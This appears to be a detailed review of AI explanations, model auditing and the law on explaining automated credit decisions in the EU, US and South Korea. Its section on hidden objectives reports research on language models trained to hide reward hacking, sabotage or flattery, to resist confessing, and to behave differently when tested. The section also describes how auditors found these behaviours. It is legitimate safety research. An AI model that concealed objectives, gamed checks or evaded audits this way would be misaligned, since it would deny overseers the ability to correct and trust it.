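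The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. For a similar apartment with two bathrooms, participants without a model made better estimates than those with one.

The likely reason is information overload. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual almost eliminated the difference. People who could see the weights also did better in the third experiment, where they estimated every price before seeing the model.

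The participants were laypeople recruited online, so developers might do better. But loan officers could make the same mistake. An officer who carefully checks the sum may never ask whether a short credit history only means that the applicant moved from abroad. A note such as "credit file begins on date of arrival" would probably help the officer more than a clearer display of the weights.

### Hidden objectives in language models

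Language models can have faults that are harder to anticipate than a tag in a photograph. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams of researchers a model with a hidden objective and asked them to find out what was wrong with it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model's developers had trained it to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so.

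The three teams that found the objective had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams examined the model's internal features, searched its training data and tried to elicit the objective in its responses, so the result shows the value of broad access rather than of explanations alone.

People can attempt such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave it to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out an investigation by itself. In one example, the agent used the model's internal features to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings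 raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were essential to the successes. Anthropic had used this exercise while developing the agent, which may have inflated the figures.

A larger benchmark, *AuditBench*, gave a less favourable result for interpretability. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and also trained them not to confess. An agent could chat with each model and use one additional tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

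| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with a prescribed opening for the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools only send prompts, written by a second language model, and read the results. One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only praise. When the agent had a model with this behaviour write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies and found the bias.

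Tools that read or change a model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made it slightly worse on models trained more strongly against confession. This was partly because the agent failed to use what it found. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. One of its active internal features represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Like the people in Adebayo and colleagues' study, the agent had evidence of a fault but no specific fault in mind to connect it with.

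The two results are not directly comparable because AuditBench did not let its agent search the training data, and its models differ from the one in the original exercise. Attempts to expose a replica of that original model through prompts alone failed. Still, AuditBench is broader, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, reports that current tools for reading a model's internals do not clearly help auditing agents.

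*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, which can reveal whether the model already has it. The auditor needs to suspect the behaviour but does not need to know what triggers it. The method distinguished models that had looked identical in ordinary tests, though the researchers have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

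Human reviewers still matter. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's automated audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. The audit's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging obscured the incriminating transcripts. A researcher who read the most suspicious of about 2,100 transcripts per model classified all five models correctly within two hours. These saboteurs made no effort to hide, so the result is weak evidence that reviewers could catch models that do.

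A model might also behave well because it can tell that it is being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how hard it was to distinguish audit transcripts from real use. The transcripts scored only 4.6% for realism, but 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tools and code. If a model behaves differently in tests, more held-out prompts will not reveal the fault, which is a good reason to keep improving tools that examine its internals.

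### When an explanation beats a held-out test

Explanations have an advantage over testing on held-out cases when those cases share the fault, the explanation uses terms that people understand, and someone involved knows enough to object. The asthma rule met all three conditions. It was a short statement about a familiar illness, and the doctors knew how hospitals treated it. Explanations of tabular models often meet these conditions too, so a lender should show its network's main features to an experienced credit analyst before using the network.

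The advantage is much smaller for images, because a person has to recognise the fault in a pattern of highlighted pixels, and an unexpected blur may not form a recognisable pattern. It is also smaller when someone already suspects a specific fault, because a direct test, such as swapping the names on CVs, is usually more reliable.

Developers can sometimes test the data without examining the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small programs that each look for one difference between positive and negative COVID-19 X-rays. The programs could identify the diagnosis from sharpness and contrast in one popular public dataset, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Each program detects only the shortcut it was built for, so a clean result does not rule out others.

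After deployment, developers often wait months or years to learn whether a prediction was right. A lender that tracks each feature's average contribution to the model's predictions would notice the misreported utilisation figures long before the first borrowers default. Much of the research concerns this stage after deployment. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review of 219 papers, found that auditing before deployment receives much less attention, and that researchers have not done enough to test how reliable the explanations are.

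If an explanation shows that reminder letters dominate the network's scores, the lender should remove them from the inputs, retrain the network and test it on held-out records. The accuracy will probably fall, but the new figure will be a better guide to how the network performs on applicants, who can't have received a reminder because they don't yet have a loan.

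## What the law requires to be explained

A lender that refuses an applicant may have to explain why, because several laws give people a claim to an explanation. These laws differ in who has to explain, what triggers the duty and how much detail is enough.

| Law | Who must explain, and to whom | When | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation behind an automated decision, to the person affected | On request, normally within a month | The procedure and principles it actually applied |
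| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender, to the consumer | On request, from 20 November 2026 | The credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system, to the deployer | With the system, from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | How to interpret and use the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, to the person affected | On request, from 2 August 2026, though its present effect is unclear | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
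| Regulation B (US) | The creditor, to the applicant | Within 30 days of a completed application, or on request | The specific main reasons |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | A business that offers "high-impact" AI, to the person affected | From 22 January 2026 | The main criteria and principles, as far as technically feasible |

### The dispute over the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

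That list does not include an explanation, which appears only in recital 71, a passage in the preamble that gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. Article 15(1)(h) does create a duty, but it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which is vaguer than an explanation. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for what an organisation must tell people when it obtains their data, usually before it has decided anything.

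Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR therefore gave people only a right to learn how a system works in general. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for example to contest a decision. On the first reading, the lender could send every applicant the same leaflet about income, utilisation and credit history. On the second, it would have to tell the refused applicant how those three figures affected the decision.

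### When a bureau's score counts as a decision

Before the courts settled that question, they had to decide who owed the information. When a German bank refused someone because of a SCHUFA score, it used to refer them to SCHUFA. SCHUFA would reply that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision (Hubrig, 2026, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*).

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score, such as a bank, relies on it heavily when deciding about a contract. The duty to explain then falls on the credit bureau, which has the formula. The bank cannot explain the calculation because it has not seen the formula.

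*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a lawyer's account of the later German rulings, lists three conditions for requiring an explanation: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. A lender meets all three if it calculates its own scores and refuses everyone below 350 without human review. If it instead bought an applicant's score of 280 from a bureau, the bureau would have to explain that score. The lender would still have to explain its cutoff, because the bureau didn't choose it.

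### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the dispute over Article 15 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The bureau told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

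An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the bureau had not explained enough. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce that decision, the city found that the bureau had complied, although it had told her nothing new. She went to court again, and an expert for the Vienna court listed the minimum the bureau should disclose: her data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check the answer, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the bureau had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

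The EU court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. Its main argument, which was close to Selbst and Powles's, was that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively use their right to contest it. The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise form that the person can understand.

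Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy the legal requirement to explain. The court also ruled that complexity is no excuse for not explaining, so a lender using a network that nobody can follow owes the same explanation as a lender using a points table.

The English judgment requires that people can understand which of their data the organisation used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", as does Pfitzer's account of German law. A bare list of the three features would satisfy the judgment's wording but not this addition, although the requirement to explain the procedure and principles probably rules out such a list anyway.

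As one way to explain a credit profile, the court suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017. The lender might write:

"We calculated your score from your income of 30,000, your credit utilisation of 60% and your four years of credit history. You scored 280 points, and we approve loans for applicants with 350 points or more. If your utilisation had been 36% and everything else the same, you would have scored 352 points and we would have approved the loan."

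This letter probably meets the standard for the credit formula. A counterfactual alone is riskier for the lender's second model, because it would leave out the extra rule that took 60 points off the applicant's score, which is surely one of the principles the lender applied. The court said only that a national court "could" find such information sufficient.

The words "actually applied" also matter for post-hoc methods, which the judgment does not discuss. If a method such as LIME gives the wrong main reason, the lender has explained a procedure it did not apply. CK's case shows how badly an explanation can fail on this point, since weighting her data equally gave her very good credit, but the assessment the phone company used led to a refusal. The court held that the bureau would have to explain that discrepancy if the Vienna court confirmed it.

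Someone who suspects that their data is wrong needs a different part of Article 15, the opening sentence, which entitles people to see the personal data an organisation holds about them. In the court's view, this includes a credit profile that the organisation has generated itself. The applicant whose bank had raised the card limit could use this right to discover the outdated 60%.

### Trade secrets

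Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret allowed it to withhold any further information from CK. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A bureau's formula may well qualify. Austrian law went further and generally barred access to personal data if that access would compromise a trade secret.

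The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. A company that wants to withhold allegedly secret information must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much of it, if any, the person may see.

For the credit formula, a judge could look at the four numbers and decide that the lender should tell the applicant that utilisation took off the most points, but not that each percentage point takes off exactly three. The judge could also compare the lender's letter with the formula, which the applicant cannot do. The Vienna court had wanted a check like this because a company could otherwise send people false information without anyone noticing.

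Explaining a score conflicts most with keeping the model secret when the model is simple. The letter above contains the applicant's three figures and the score. Four applicants whose figures differ enough could pool their letters and solve four equations for the constant and the three weights. Four such letters about a neural network would reveal very little of the model. A lender with a readable model therefore has more to lose from a good explanation, unless it has decided to publish the points, as SCHUFA did with its standard score in March 2026.

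### SCHUFA before the German Federal Court of Justice

On 21 October 2026 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, decided four cases about letters that SCHUFA had sent in 2023. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the reasoning in the four judgments (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25) is almost identical. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the court sent the cases back to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden, which had ruled partly against SCHUFA a year earlier.

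In the leading case, a man had received a table of all the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous 12 months. For each score, the table rated groups of data, which SCHUFA calls data types, from "++" to "--". Rijo lists these as general data such as date of birth, past payment defaults, credit activity in the past year, use of credit, length of credit history and, in some cases, address data. Pfitzer reports that the man's estimated probability of meeting his obligations varied between 2.13% and 22.43% across inquiries from the same bank, and that the letter did not explain why.

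The Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the most influential criteria, and had considered it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the man. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed, holding that a person can demand an explanation of the calculation only if a company relied decisively on the score when it made, carried out or ended a contract. This may exclude the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person's own information and never sends to companies. The Dresden court now has to establish whether that is true.

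Few customers can prove how a bank used their score, so the Federal Court of Justice made the proof much easier, relying on the principle that people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice. The person has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed soon after. Six higher regional courts had required more proof. Once the person has shown both, the court presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to rebut the presumption. SCHUFA could not do so merely by pointing out that banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight banks give the score in practice.

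If the score was decisive, the letters of 2023 were not good enough. Pfitzer summarises what SCHUFA would have to explain:

- the criteria by which it arrived at the rating for each data type
- how it weighed the data types against each other
- any obvious puzzles, such as very different scores for the same person

SCHUFA does not have to supply a complex formula or describe each step of the calculation. The court also rejected the general objection that explaining a score would reveal a trade secret. But it found that the GDPR does not entitle people to learn how scientifically sound a scoring model is. That information would go beyond explaining how SCHUFA reached the score and towards justifying its use.

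These requirements are easy to apply to a points table. The lender could say that a utilisation of 60% counts as poor because it is above 50%, and that utilisation accounts for half the gap to the average applicant. A neural network may have no single weight to report for utilisation, and two honest bureaus could report different weights for the same score if they used different attribution methods or baselines.

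Hubrig welcomes the easier proof but objects that people can now find out how they were scored only after they have been refused a loan or a flat. In Hubrig's view, the ruling turns a right of self-determination into a way of limiting damage afterwards. The wording of the GDPR partly supports the court, since Article 15(1)(h) refers to the automated decisions in Article 22, which must have serious effects. But Article 15(1)(h) requires meaningful information "at least in those cases", which allows a wider reading.

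A new German rule on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect a month after the rulings. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a decision by Germany's data protection authorities, treats the rule as another exception to the ban in Article 22. Organisations still need a separate legal basis for using the data. Such an exception does not remove the duty to explain, because the Federal Court of Justice held that the right to information does not depend on whether the automated decision was lawful.

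### Consumer credit in the EU

Many lenders have a person approve or refuse the loan after looking at a score. In these cases, the GDPR's right to explanation may not apply, because the decision is not based solely on automated processing. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive fills much of this gap, because Article 18(8) applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

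The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell consumers about these rights, a duty that is less explicit in the GDPR.

Member states have to write a directive's rules into national law. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report on the German law, gives 20 November 2025 as the deadline for doing so. The rules apply from 20 November 2026 and cover most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

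The directive is easier for a refused applicant to use than the German rulings, because an applicant for a consumer loan has to show only that automated processing played a part in the assessment, not that a score was decisive. But the duty to explain falls on the lender, who may know nothing about a purchased score except the number. An applicant may therefore still need the directive for an explanation of the lender's assessment and the GDPR for an explanation of the bureau's calculation.

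### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including AI that assesses people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Two of the Act's articles concern explanations for the people who use a system rather than those it affects.

Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for a deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover details such as the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where applicable, its ability to supply information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. An overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and disregard it when necessary. If the lender bought its network from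 a supplier, the supplier would have to meet these requirements for the lender, and the loan officer would be the overseer.

The Act applies only to systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. A points table that the lender's staff set by hand probably falls outside this definition, while a network fitted to past loans falls within it. The GDPR makes no such distinction, so the lender has to explain a fully automated refusal whichever it uses.

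The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Its preamble cites delays in preparing the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply. For credit scoring, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The regulation did not change the text of Articles 13 and 14. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments in order, and they go directly from Article 11 to Article 17.

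### Whether the Act requires explainability methods

These articles don't name LIME, SHAP or any other method, and they don't ban opaque models. A provider could argue that good documentation is enough. For example, the provider could tell the lender what share of applicants at each score repaid their loans and warn that the network is unreliable for people who have recently moved from abroad. A loan officer could then interpret a score of 280 without knowing which features produced it. The Act also requires information that helps explain an output only "where applicable", and Article 14 refers to available interpretation tools without obliging anyone to develop new ones.

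However, it is hard to see how an officer can oversee individual decisions without knowing what drove them. An officer who sees only a score of 280 cannot tell whether it reflects heavy debts or a misreported card limit. Sovrano and colleagues treat the Act as containing explainability requirements and rate how well methods such as LIME and SHAP meet them.

The second argument is stronger for systems that sort individual people than for systems that, for example, forecast electricity demand. But it supports requiring information about individual outputs, not a particular method of producing that information. A lender that uses a readable formula can provide the information with simple arithmetic. A lender that uses a neural network will probably need a post-hoc method, and the Act lets the lender choose which one but holds it responsible for the result.

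### Article 86 and the Digital Omnibus

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* reproduces the text.

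Article 86 appears to have kept its original application date of 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe writes that the Omnibus left dates unchanged unless it specifically addressed them. None of the 11 changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, concerns Article 86.

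People may not be able to use the right yet, a question only a court can settle. The rules that classify a system as high-risk, in section 1 of Chapter III, do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then no system is legally "high-risk", so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 but did not.

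If the applicant is right, deployers already owe people explanations, but their suppliers do not yet have to provide the information that Article 13 requires. This gap lasts 16 months. During it, a lender that bought an opaque network would have to obtain the information by contract or work out its own explanation by running the network.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. In consumer lending, the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive will cover most cases. Article 86 matters more in hiring, where a manager may choose among candidates whom a system has ranked. The GDPR's right may not apply because a person made the decision, and hiring has no equivalent of the credit directive. A rejected candidate could then use Article 86 to ask the employer what part the ranking played.

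### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before anyone used neural networks for credit. A creditor that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application. It must either include the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the creditor has 30 days to answer.

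The American duty applies whether a person, a points table or a neural network made the decision. In this respect it is wider than the GDPR's, although it covers only credit and requires a much less detailed explanation. The creditor must state the principal reasons for the decision, and can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet internal standards.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. The creditor may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant will find it odd. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

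The lender could therefore list only "credit utilisation" and "income" in its notice. It would not have to mention the 60%, the score of 280 or what would have led to approval. Under another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relies on a score from a credit bureau must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it.

### Two lawful answers to the same refusal

The commentary describes two ways to select the reasons for a refusal based on a scoring system. The creditor can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or make the same comparison with only those applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for approval. It may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to either.

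Suppose the lender's just-approved applicants have an average income of 45, a utilisation of 50 and two years of credit history. Their average score is 300 + 180 − 150 + 20 = 350. The two comparisons give these results:

| | Refused applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Difference | Average of just-approved applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +120 | +160 | −40 | +180 | −60 |
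| Credit utilisation | −180 | −120 | −60 | −150 | −30 |
| Years of credit history | +40 | +60 | −20 | +20 | +20 |
| **Score, including the constant of 300** | **280** | **400** | **−120** | **350** | **−70** |

A notice based on all applicants would list utilisation as the main reason, followed by income and credit history. A notice based on applicants who were narrowly approved would list income first and utilisation second, and would leave out credit history because it counts in the applicant's favour in that comparison. Both notices are accurate, and the commentary allows both methods.

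The reason given in the notice can affect what the applicant does next. Someone who reads "credit utilisation" may pay down a card, while someone who reads "income" may conclude that they can do nothing until they find a better job. A large enough change in either would bring approval, but neither notice has to include this information.

The comparison with just-approved applicants accounts for exactly the 70 points that the applicant lacked, but it depends on who is in that group. Its members make up for short credit histories with higher incomes, so the applicant's income looks worse beside theirs than beside the average applicant's. The commentary at least requires the lender to compare the applicant with a whole group, so the lender cannot pick one convenient person.

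The commentary's methods assume that each factor has its own points. A neural network has none, so a lender has to compute substitutes. Shapley values, with one of the two groups as the baseline, are a natural choice because for the credit formula they give exactly the differences in the table. For a network, the lender would also have to show that the attributions describe factors that caused the refusal.

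The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator responsible for Regulation B, addressed such models in two circulars. In 2022 it took the position that a creditor may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that creditors must be able to validate them. In the 2023 circular, it said that a creditor may not tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form of common reasons for refusal if the real one is missing. For example, if a creditor cut someone's credit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

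Circulars are guidance, and the bureau can withdraw them without changing the rules they interpret. The statute and Regulation B would still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons.

### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering high-risk AI in areas such as lending, employment and housing. As enacted, it required a deployer to tell people the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, how and to what degree the AI system contributed to it, and what kinds of data the system used and where the data came from. It also let people correct wrong data and appeal the decision. In 2025, before these duties had taken effect, the legislature postponed them to June 2026 to allow time for changes, so the current requirements may differ from those enacted in 2024.

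South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used to screen loan applications. Affected people should be able to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result. Businesses that offer such AI must prepare a plan for explaining its results, the main criteria it used and an outline of its training data.

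Both the right and the duty apply only as far as an explanation is technically feasible, which is the main difference from the EU. A Korean lender that uses an opaque network could argue that nobody can explain a particular refusal in more detail. The EU court rejected this argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and the American bureau concluded in its 2022 circular that a creditor should not use a model if it cannot explain the model's refusals. The Korean approach doesn't demand explanations that nobody can truthfully give, but it gives lenders a reason to choose models they cannot explain, unless regulators ask whether a more readable model would have been adequate.

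## Using explanations to check that a system complies with the law

An explanation is only one kind of evidence about whether a lender's system obeys the law. An auditor can also examine outcomes, such as who gets a loan, and records, such as which data and model version produced a decision. The best evidence depends on the legal question.

| Question | Best evidence | What an explanation adds |
|---|---|---|
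| Did the system use a forbidden characteristic, or a stand-in for it? | The list of inputs, data on applicants and test runs | A hint about which inputs to examine |
| Do results differ between groups? | Outcomes for each group | The factor behind the difference |
| Is the stated reason the real one? | New runs of the model | Nothing, because it is the claim under test |
| Can the human overseer interpret the output? | Tests of the overseers | Part of what the overseers have to interpret |
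| Can someone reconstruct a past decision? | Logs and stored model versions | A record of what the lender told the applicant |

### Forbidden characteristics and stand-ins

A lender discriminates directly if it treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. It discriminates indirectly if it applies a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. The corresponding American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Protected characteristics vary by country and field. EU-wide law, for example, covers ethnic origin in consumer services but age only in employment.

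An auditor looking for direct discrimination can start with the model's list of inputs. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues fitted a loan model to a public German dataset and used LIME to explain why it rated one applicant a bad risk. The main reasons in LIME's explanation were a low current account balance and young age. The data had columns for age and sex, so an auditor could tell without LIME that the model used age. The explanation adds that age probably mattered for this applicant.

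If there is no such column, the model may still use a stand-in. Nannini, in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, cites the argument that removing race or gender from a model does not prevent discrimination, because other variables can carry the same information. Suppose the law forbids the lender to use age, and everyone in its records first borrowed at 18. Years of credit history then equal age minus 18, and the credit formula gives the same scores as this one:

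Score = 300 + 4 × income − 3 × credit utilisation + 10 × (age − 18)

The lender never asks for anyone's age, but every year of age is worth 10 points.

An attribution can miss this, because credit history contributes the same −20 points whether or not it tracks age. The version of SHAP that divides contributions among correlated features would wrongly suggest that the formula includes age, but it could alert an auditor that credit history is standing in for age.

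A more direct method is to try to predict applicants' ages from the lender's inputs. If this works, the inputs contain a stand-in for age, and the auditor can check how much the model relies on it. But the auditor needs to know the applicants' ages, and lenders often lack such data. In the United States, for example, Regulation B generally forbids creditors to ask about race, with exceptions such as mortgage applications.

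### Differences between groups

Suppose an employer's screening system selects 60% of the applicants in one group and 42% in another. The ratio of the two rates is 42 / 60 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths guideline, which US federal agencies published in 1978 for hiring and promotion, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. An auditor can calculate this ratio without an explanation of the system, or even knowing whether a computer or a person made the selection.

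The guideline is a rule of thumb, and it works badly for small groups. If the employer selects six of ten applicants in one group and four of ten in the other, the ratio is 0.67. One more selection in the second group raises it to 0.83. A ratio below 0.80 also doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to justify the criterion that caused it.

To do so, the employer has to know which criterion that was, and here an explanation helps. Suppose two ethnic groups apply to the lender. Both have an average income of 40 and an average utilisation of 40, but one has an average of eight years of credit history and the other only four, because many of its members moved from abroad:

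| | Group with long histories | Group with short histories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Income | +160 | +160 | 0 |
| Credit utilisation | −120 | −120 | 0 |
| Years of credit history | +80 | +40 | −40 |
| **Average score** | **420** | **380** | **−40** |

Credit history accounts for the whole gap, so the lender must justify using it. Both averages are above 350, but the gap still affects people near the threshold. At a utilisation of 40, someone with eight years of history needs an income of 22.5 to get a loan, while someone with four years needs 32.5.

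The attribution does not show whether the justification succeeds. The lender also needs evidence that people with short histories default more often, and a good answer to the question of whether a less harmful rule would work as well. For example, the lender could stop awarding points after the fifth year. If everyone had their group's average history, this would reduce the gap from 40 points to 10. The lender can test on past loans how much less accurately such a model predicts defaults.

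### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An auditor who can run the model can apply Sullivan's test to refusal letters by replacing the features not given as reasons in a letter with average values and checking whether the result is still a refusal. Testing a random sample of 500 letters gives an error rate, which is more useful than one striking mistake.

The auditor also has to know which comparison the lender made, because a different comparison can give a different main reason. If the lender didn't record it, the lender can later pick a comparison that supports almost any letter it sent.

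### Whether the overseer can interpret the output

Clearly showing users the weight a model gives each feature is weak evidence that a system meets the oversight requirement in Article 14 of the AI Act. In an experiment with New York apartments, people who saw a model's weights corrected an obvious error less often than people who did not.

A better check is to test the overseers. An auditor could give loan officers 40 old applications, ten of them with planted errors such as an outdated card limit, and count how many errors they catch with and without the explanation. If the explanation makes no difference, the lender may need a different display or more training. Damen and colleagues also recommend fitting the presentation to the overseers' expertise and showing the model's accuracy and stability alongside the explanation.

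### Whether someone can reconstruct a past decision

To reconstruct the refusal, an auditor needs the three input figures, the model version, the threshold and any change a loan officer made. The score of 280 alone is not enough, because an applicant with an income of 40, a utilisation of 80 and six years of history would get the same score.

The AI Act covers much of this for high-risk systems. According to Sovrano and colleagues, Article 11 and Annex IV require providers to document a system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically (Article 12). Providers must keep the documentation for ten years, but providers and deployers need to keep the logs under their control for only six months, unless other law sets a different period. If an applicant sues after eight months, the log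 of the decision could therefore already have been deleted, even though the documentation still exists. Banks must keep logs as part of the records that financial services law requires.

A lender should log more than the inputs when a system can give different results for the same input. LIME can give different weights each time it runs, so the lender should store the explanation it sent. If the lender uses a language model, it should also store the output, because the model can answer the same question differently.

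Models that update themselves as new data arrive are even harder to check. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) points out that banks must follow set procedures when they change a model, but that it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model. Without a copy of the model from the day of the refusal, an auditor can only test a later version.

### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

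In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues published a ranking of ten common explanation methods by how well they fit the AI Act's requirements. They chose methods that appeared in at least ten of 30 survey articles. A legal expert on the team translated the Act's provisions into properties an explanation should have, and the team rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property.

Article 86 gives an affected person the right to an explanation, which must cover a single decision that has already been made. The explanation should name the features that influenced the output and no others, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and be short. Resistance to manipulation is given half weight. For Article 11, the explanation must describe the whole model in advance and in detail, so LIME and counterfactual searches do not qualify.

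The score for a provision is the average of a method's results for faithfulness, robustness and, where the law is relevant to it, complexity. For Article 86, SHAP gets 5 out of 5 for faithfulness, 4 for robustness and 3 for brevity, so its score is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80. SHAP came first for every provision:

| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP (0.80) | Anchors (0.68) | RuleSHAP (0.67) |
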